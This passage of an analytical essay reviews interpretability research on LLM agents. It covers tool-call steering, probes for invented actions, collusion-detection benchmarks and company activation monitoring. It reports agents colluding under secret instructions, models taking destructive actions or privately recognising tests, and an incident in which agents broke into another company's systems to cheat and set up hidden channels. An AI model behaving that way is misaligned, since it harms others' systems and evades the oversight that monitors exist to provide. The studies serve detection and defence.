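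The strong claim is more plausible if it concerns explanations short enough for people to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression. For them, a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and still lets people predict new ones. They point out that researchers know every weight in a neural network and can calculate every output, yet don't understand how it works. In the same way, people might understand every agent in a system and still need new concepts to understand the whole. Their example of a flock of birds doesn't establish this, because simulations have produced realistic flocks from a few rules about how each bird responds to its neighbours.

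To test whether explanations of models add up to an explanation of the system, researchers first need explanations of the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a *harness*, the code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. Two studies from late 2026 examine the internals of models working inside a harness.

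### How a model decides to call a tool

At each turn, an agent's model chooses between calling a tool and replying in text. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's tool calls begin with a special marker, so the first token it writes reveals the decision.

They assembled 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept only pairs in which the model called a tool for the first verb and replied in text for the second. Activation patching then located the decision. When they replaced one activation in layer 24 of a "discuss" prompt with its value from the matching "write" prompt, the model called a tool in all 200 pairs they had set aside for testing. They used the other 300 pairs to calculate a *tool-call vector*:

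μ = the average of h(write) − h(discuss),

where h is the layer-24 activation at the end of the prompt. Adding μ made the model call a tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts.

They also looked for the cause of the difference. With a neutral verb, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85, and with verbs like "discuss" it was 0.004. Removing the part of the prompt that shows how to format a tool call lowered both almost to zero. Keeping only that template from the harness's text raised both to nearly 1. Gong and colleagues conclude that the template creates a strong tendency to call tools, which "discuss" suppresses and "write" mostly does not. Disabling the five internal features that suppressed calls most strongly raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from zero to 25.5 per cent. This supports their account, but the model still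 replied in text to about three-quarters of those prompts, which means much of the suppression had other causes.

The template is part of the harness, so an engineer could change the model's decisions by rewriting the template. Even this explanation of a single model is therefore partly about how the model connects to the rest of the system.

Gong and colleagues next applied the same vector to telecom runs from *τ²-Bench*, where prompts had more than 5,000 tokens and offered at least 16 tools. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7 per cent of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70 per cent of the turns where the model had replied in text. A random vector of the same size stopped 1.5 per cent of calls and produced none. Across seven models, the average of the two success rates ranged from 48 to 85 per cent. The vector clearly affects decisions in realistic runs, but subtracting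 it left most of Qwen3-8B's tool calls in place.

The study does not cover which tool the model chooses, what input it gives the tool or whether the task succeeds. A similar analysis of the rebooking assistant could help explain why the planner called the retriever instead of answering straight away. That decision was sensible, but the run failed because of what the retriever returned.

### Why a web agent invents page elements

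Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, started from a failure instead. They had Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the harness listed the actions available on the page and the model had to choose one. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, the model tried to type into a search box that was not listed, although it could have clicked "Shop".

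Earlier probes located failing steps from the activations of a model that read the finished log, but Aghzal and colleagues probed the acting model. A probe on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, predicted invented actions with an AUC of 0.80. They also trained a probe at a slightly later position and steered the model by pushing its activations along the direction this probe had learned. This corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6 per cent to about 10 per cent.

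That would be a useful repair, but the researchers could not turn it into an explanation. When they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the probes became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect, because the direction had partly captured the format of the list. They also looked for the internal parts responsible. The best combination of changes they found strengthened every attention head in one layer and weakened three MLP layers, but it corrected only 8.9 per cent of the invented actions.

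Tracing the decision to one part of the input was no easier. Scrambling the list of actions changed the model's choice only if the model had no other source for it. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before and could recover it from its record of past actions. Activation patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect, and such pairs are hard to construct for an agent. Removing the action the model had chosen led to an invented action in only 38 per cent of cases, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable.

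Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current methods can detect and steer the decision but not explain how the model makes it. Anyone who hopes to explain a system by adding up explanations of its models is therefore missing one of them. But this finding does not support the strong claim, because the researchers were trying to explain one model at one step, and a complete explanation of that model might still have been enough.

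Whether an action counts as invented also depends on the harness. If the harness's software had missed a real search box, the model's attempt to use that box would count as an invention. An engineer would find the fault by comparing the harness's list with the page, and analyzing the model's activations could not replace that check.

### Reading several agents at once

Collusion is a good test case because a single agent can't collude. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) first define collusion as communication within a group that causes its members to take harmful actions. They then drop the causation requirement, because checking it would mean rerunning the group with messages removed. Their benchmark, NARCBench, tests whether someone can detect collusion by combining readings from the individual models.

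In the main part, four agents discuss a choice and vote on it. There are 50 scenarios, each run once with an honest group and once with two agents under secret instructions to steer the vote. A probe gives every agent a score, which is higher if the agent's activations resemble those of a colluder. The researchers compare five ways of combining the agents' scores or activations into one number for the group. The two simplest are

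peak = the highest score,

split = the average of the two highest scores − the average of the two lowest.

Suppose four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0. The peak is 2.0, and the split, the mean of the top two scores minus the mean of the other two, is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. If only one agent stood out, with scores of 2.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the peak would still be 2.0 but the split would fall to 1.0. The split can therefore distinguish a suspicious pair from a lone outlier, but it assumes exactly two agents are colluding. The other three methods train classifiers on the whole group or measure how similar the agents' activations are.

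| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New committee discussions | AUC of 1.00 for all four models tested |
| A card game in which two players signal covertly | AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 with the best method for each model |
| Six other kinds of task, such as code review (Llama-3.1-70B) | Best method catches 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Two agents that approve each other's work without instructions to collude (Qwen3-32B) | AUC of 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the method |

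The researchers trained the probes only on committee discussions, so the last three rows test how well they transfer. No method was best in every test, and in the last one, three of the five methods did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues add that the agents may simply have judged each other's work badly, in which case some of the behavior labeled as collusion was not collusion.

### Did the probes detect an instruction or a decision?

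In NARCBench's own tasks, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent decided to follow it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. It used the same 50 scenarios with a different model, Qwen3-14B. The table shows how well three probes distinguished colluders from these refusers.

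| What the probe learned to distinguish | AUC with the instruction in the prompt | AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from honest agents, as in NARCBench | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Colluders from honest agents and refusers | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Agents that chose to collude from agents that chose not to | 0.93 | 0.73 |

NARCBench's method did no better than chance. The second probe looked perfect, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying they had declined, which the probe could detect. Once Mohsin and Rahman removed that sentence, the instruction, and the agents' private messages, the probe lost most of its advantage. In repeat tests with two other models and with a code-review task, the AUC fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

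The third probe could not rely on the instruction, because all the agents it learned from had the same prompt and made their own choices. Its results suggest that the activations contain some information about the decision, but it was still a weak alarm. Its best version caught 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and training it on more examples did not help.

Timing also affects how easily collusion can be detected. NARCBench scores its committee discussions after the vote. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, a rule that checked only for votes for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote and detected nothing before it.

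The probes do respond to more than the wording of a prompt. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to pursue the colluders' goal without any instruction, and the second probe distinguished them, with an AUC of 0.995, from agents trained on honest replies. At its usual threshold, however, it also flagged 21 per cent of the runs with honestly trained agents. The training may also have left a trace unrelated to the goal. In a separate experiment, removing the probe's direction from colluders' activations lowered the share of successful attempts from 41 to 26 per cent, while removing a random direction did not. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probe as mostly detecting an active goal that the agent has not refused.

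Even a good reading of each agent's goal would not be enough to predict what the agents do. In 588 of the 1,000 attempts, at least one colluder did not vote for the chosen option, and the second probe flagged 81 per cent of these failed attempts. The honest agents may have persuaded some colluders, and other colluders may never have acted on the instruction. Predicting the vote would require knowing how the discussion changes each agent's position. This is consistent with the weak claim but is not evidence for the strong one, because nobody tried to predict the votes from the agents' goals and messages together.

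In both papers, these probes transfer poorly to collusion without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUC of 0.50 on published examples of it, while a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because the agents had discussed their plans openly. In a similar setting, Rose and colleagues found open discussion in only 2 of 229 colluding rounds. Whether a monitor would do better with the transcript or the activations may therefore depend on the system.

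### Internal analysis at AI companies

AI companies have begun to analyze the internals of their own agents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the internal representations behind destructive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, an automated process flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. One feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", activated when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

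*Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes experiments in which Anthropic strengthened a model's internal representations of emotions. Strengthening positive emotions, such as calm, made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening frustration, or representations of a cautious or perfectionist character, had the opposite effect. The experiments give causal evidence about an agent's model, and few people would have guessed the result from its behaviour alone.

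Anthropic also used attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to assess Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another method from that assessment, in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method revealed cases in which Claude's activations represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

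A model is *reward hacking* when it earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behavior and probes that detect the behavior as it happens. Goodfire's main example is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to find out how to cheat on a test. Rose and colleagues note that the agents also created unplanned communication channels and used them to coordinate.

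A probe on each agent might have detected the cheating, but it would not have shown which agents were in contact. An engineer's diagram of the system would have omitted the new channels. After the incident, investigators could add those channels to the diagram and explain the coordination in terms of agents and messages, but a prediction made beforehand from the planned connections would have been wrong. Operators therefore have reason to monitor the whole system even if the strong claim is false.

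### Predicting a failure before the run

Researchers could compare the two positions by predicting failures. For the rebooking assistant, one team would test each component separately, write a short account of how it behaves, such as "the checker approves any plan that matches the stored note", and map the connections between components. A second team would then prepare perhaps 60 altered versions of the system, some with an outdated page, some with the dates missing from stored notes, and some with two travellers' requests sharing a memory store.

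Before anyone ran these versions, the first team would predict how often each would fail and which step would go wrong first. It would make one set of predictions from the accounts of the components alone and another from those accounts and the map. A third team would make the same predictions from records of earlier runs of the whole system, without studying the components. The researchers would then run each version 20 times on a copy of the reservation system.

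If the map improved the predictions, the size of the improvement would measure how much the connections matter. The strong claim would gain support if predictions from the components and the map were poor but predictions from whole-system records were good.

Poor predictions could also have a simpler cause, which is that small errors add up over many steps. If each account is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly is only 36 per cent. The researchers could check for this by giving the first team the true state of the system after every step and asking it to predict only the next state. If single-step errors explained the poor predictions of whole runs, the remedy would be better accounts of the components. If a component behaved differently in the system than it had on the same input in isolation, the map would probably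 be missing a connection.

Researchers could also vary the number of agents. Mohsin and Rahman's committees had three to eight members, so researchers could write their accounts from groups of three and use them to simulate groups of eight. If the simulation predicted the larger groups' votes, the behaviour could be derived from the agents and their messages, even if people needed a new concept to describe it. The best evidence for the strong claim would be a simulation that correctly predicted each agent's next message but missed a pattern that appeared reliably in the larger groups.
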